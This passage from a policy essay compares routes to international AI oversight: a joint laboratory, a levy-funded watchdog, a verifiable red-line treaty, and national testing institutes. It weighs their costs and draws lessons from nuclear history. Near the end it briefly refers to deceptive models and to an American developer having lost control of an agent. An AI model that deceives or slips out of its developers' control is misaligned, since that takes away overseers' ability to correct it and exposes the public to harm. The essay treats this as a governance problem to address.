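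With CERN's budget, a laboratory could buy about 9,000 chips in a year and do a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4. The resulting model would be more capable than GPT-4, because training methods have improved, but far behind the leading companies' models. This much compute would be enough for serious research on how models work and how to control them. It could also support good models for languages and public services that companies neglect. The laboratory would still have to ask companies for access to the newest systems.

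The €30–35 billion for a European laboratory would buy around 200,000 chips over three years. A single training run on them could reach about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the level at which Belfield wants special scrutiny. A laboratory of that size could train an advanced general-purpose model, but it would be unlikely to lead because several companies would be spending more each year. It also could not use all its chips for training while hospitals and ministries were using some of them to run its models.

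Whether states fund the laboratory depends mainly on their priorities, because at €10–12 billion a year it would cost about 0.06% of the EU's annual economic output. Matching the four companies would cost well over 3%, more than many European countries spend on defence. No group of allies is likely to pay for a second AI industry, so a sole developer would have to take over or hire the existing companies, as Forethought proposes.

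A watchdog would cost so much less than a joint laboratory that its founders could charge the industry for it. A levy of 0.1% on the four companies' planned investment would raise $725 million, equal to most of the IAEA's total spending. Governments should pass this money to the watchdog by a fixed formula, so that its income does not rise whenever the companies build more. These sums are small for states, so if the watchdog ran short of money, as the IAEA has, the reason would probably be a lack of commitment.

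### Three possible sequences

The red-line campaigners want an agreement first and then a watchdog to enforce it, because they expect danger soon and doubt that more research would bind anyone. An agreement would also define what inspectors should look for.

Others would start with a laboratory, because states will accept obligations more readily in return for something they want. A small group could found it, as with Intelsat, and later offer access to their models as a reward for following safety rules. By then the laboratory would have working procedures for other countries to copy. Forethought's project would grow roughly this way.

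Belfield would begin with national institutes, which already exist and can compare methods without a treaty. An agency would then take over the practices that its members trusted. This route requires the least from governments at the beginning, but for the same reason they might never move beyond the first step.

Nuclear history offers some support for all three:

- After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States began in 1955 to sign agreements with individual countries, offering research reactors and fuel. Many of these agreements gave American inspectors the right to check how the recipient used them.
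- The IAEA opened in July 1957. It wrote its first set of safeguards rules in 1961, and these covered only small reactors.
- In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The same year the United States began to hand its inspections in other countries over to the IAEA, starting with Japan.
- The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The agency then needed a new model agreement to carry this out.

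The agency that enforces the general ban on spreading nuclear weapons was founded eleven years before the ban. When the superpowers wanted a treaty, they could give the inspections to an organisation that had been doing them for years. This is good evidence for founding a modest agency before governments agree on strict rules. This history fits Belfield's sequence best, since national inspections came before international ones.

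Supporters of a laboratory can point out that offers of reactors and fuel attracted countries before any treaty obliged them to accept inspectors. But sharing first also proved dangerous. Canada agreed in the 1950s to supply India with a research reactor in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A laboratory that handed out model weights before its inspectors were ready could repeat this mistake.

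The campaigners have a good precedent in the test ban of 1963. Years of talks had stalled over on-site inspection, but the three governments settled the treaty in less than two weeks once they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Each government could detect other tests with its own instruments, so they did not need an agency. Governments could agree on a red line for AI just as quickly if violations were as easy to detect. Violations of a limit on very large training runs might be, while those runs still need enormous data centres. A ban on deceptive models or on dangerous experiments inside a company would be harder to agree on, because other countries could not see violations from outside.

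The drawback of the gradual route was delay. Three countries had tested nuclear weapons when the IAEA opened, and five had done so by the time the NPT took effect thirteen years later. Governments had to wait until both superpowers wanted to stop the spread, which they did partly because of the Cuban missile crisis and China's first test. No institution could have created that shared interest on its own. A similar delay would be far too long for anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years.

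For that reason national institutes seem the best place to start, but governments should not wait for them to finish before negotiating a narrow ban that other countries could verify from outside. A safety laboratory could open at any time, because it doesn't need the agreement of its members' rivals, but it should not share powerful models until somebody can inspect the recipients.

### Signs that a sequence has begun

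Governments will go on announcing dialogues and pledges whether or not they intend to create an institution. Some events would be much stronger evidence:

- **Agreement first.** The United States and China sign a written text that defines a forbidden act and says how each will detect it. Putting the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into writing would count only if the text defined a major operation and gave both sides some way to check. A UN decision to open treaty negotiations would count for less if either country refused to attend.
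- **Laboratory first.** Several governments commit money for at least three years, order chips and publish the conditions on which members can use the models. In Europe, this commitment could appear in the EU budget that starts in 2028. WAICO would qualify if it opened a computing centre whose members had to follow common safety rules, but not if it only distributed Chinese models.
- **National institutes first.** American and Chinese testers examine the same model by the same method and exchange their results. A law giving foreign institutes a right to test a country's models would be stronger evidence, because a president could not withdraw it with a telephone call. The decisive step would be for governments to give a shared secretariat the authority to report that one of them had broken the rules.

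The incident channel between the United States and China may be the earliest test. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported in November that the two governments still had to settle its details. If an American developer loses control of an agent again and Washington warns Beijing before the press reports it, the channel will have achieved something a voluntary pledge can't guarantee. If Beijing learns of it from the press, there will be little reason to expect either government to open its data centres to inspectors.
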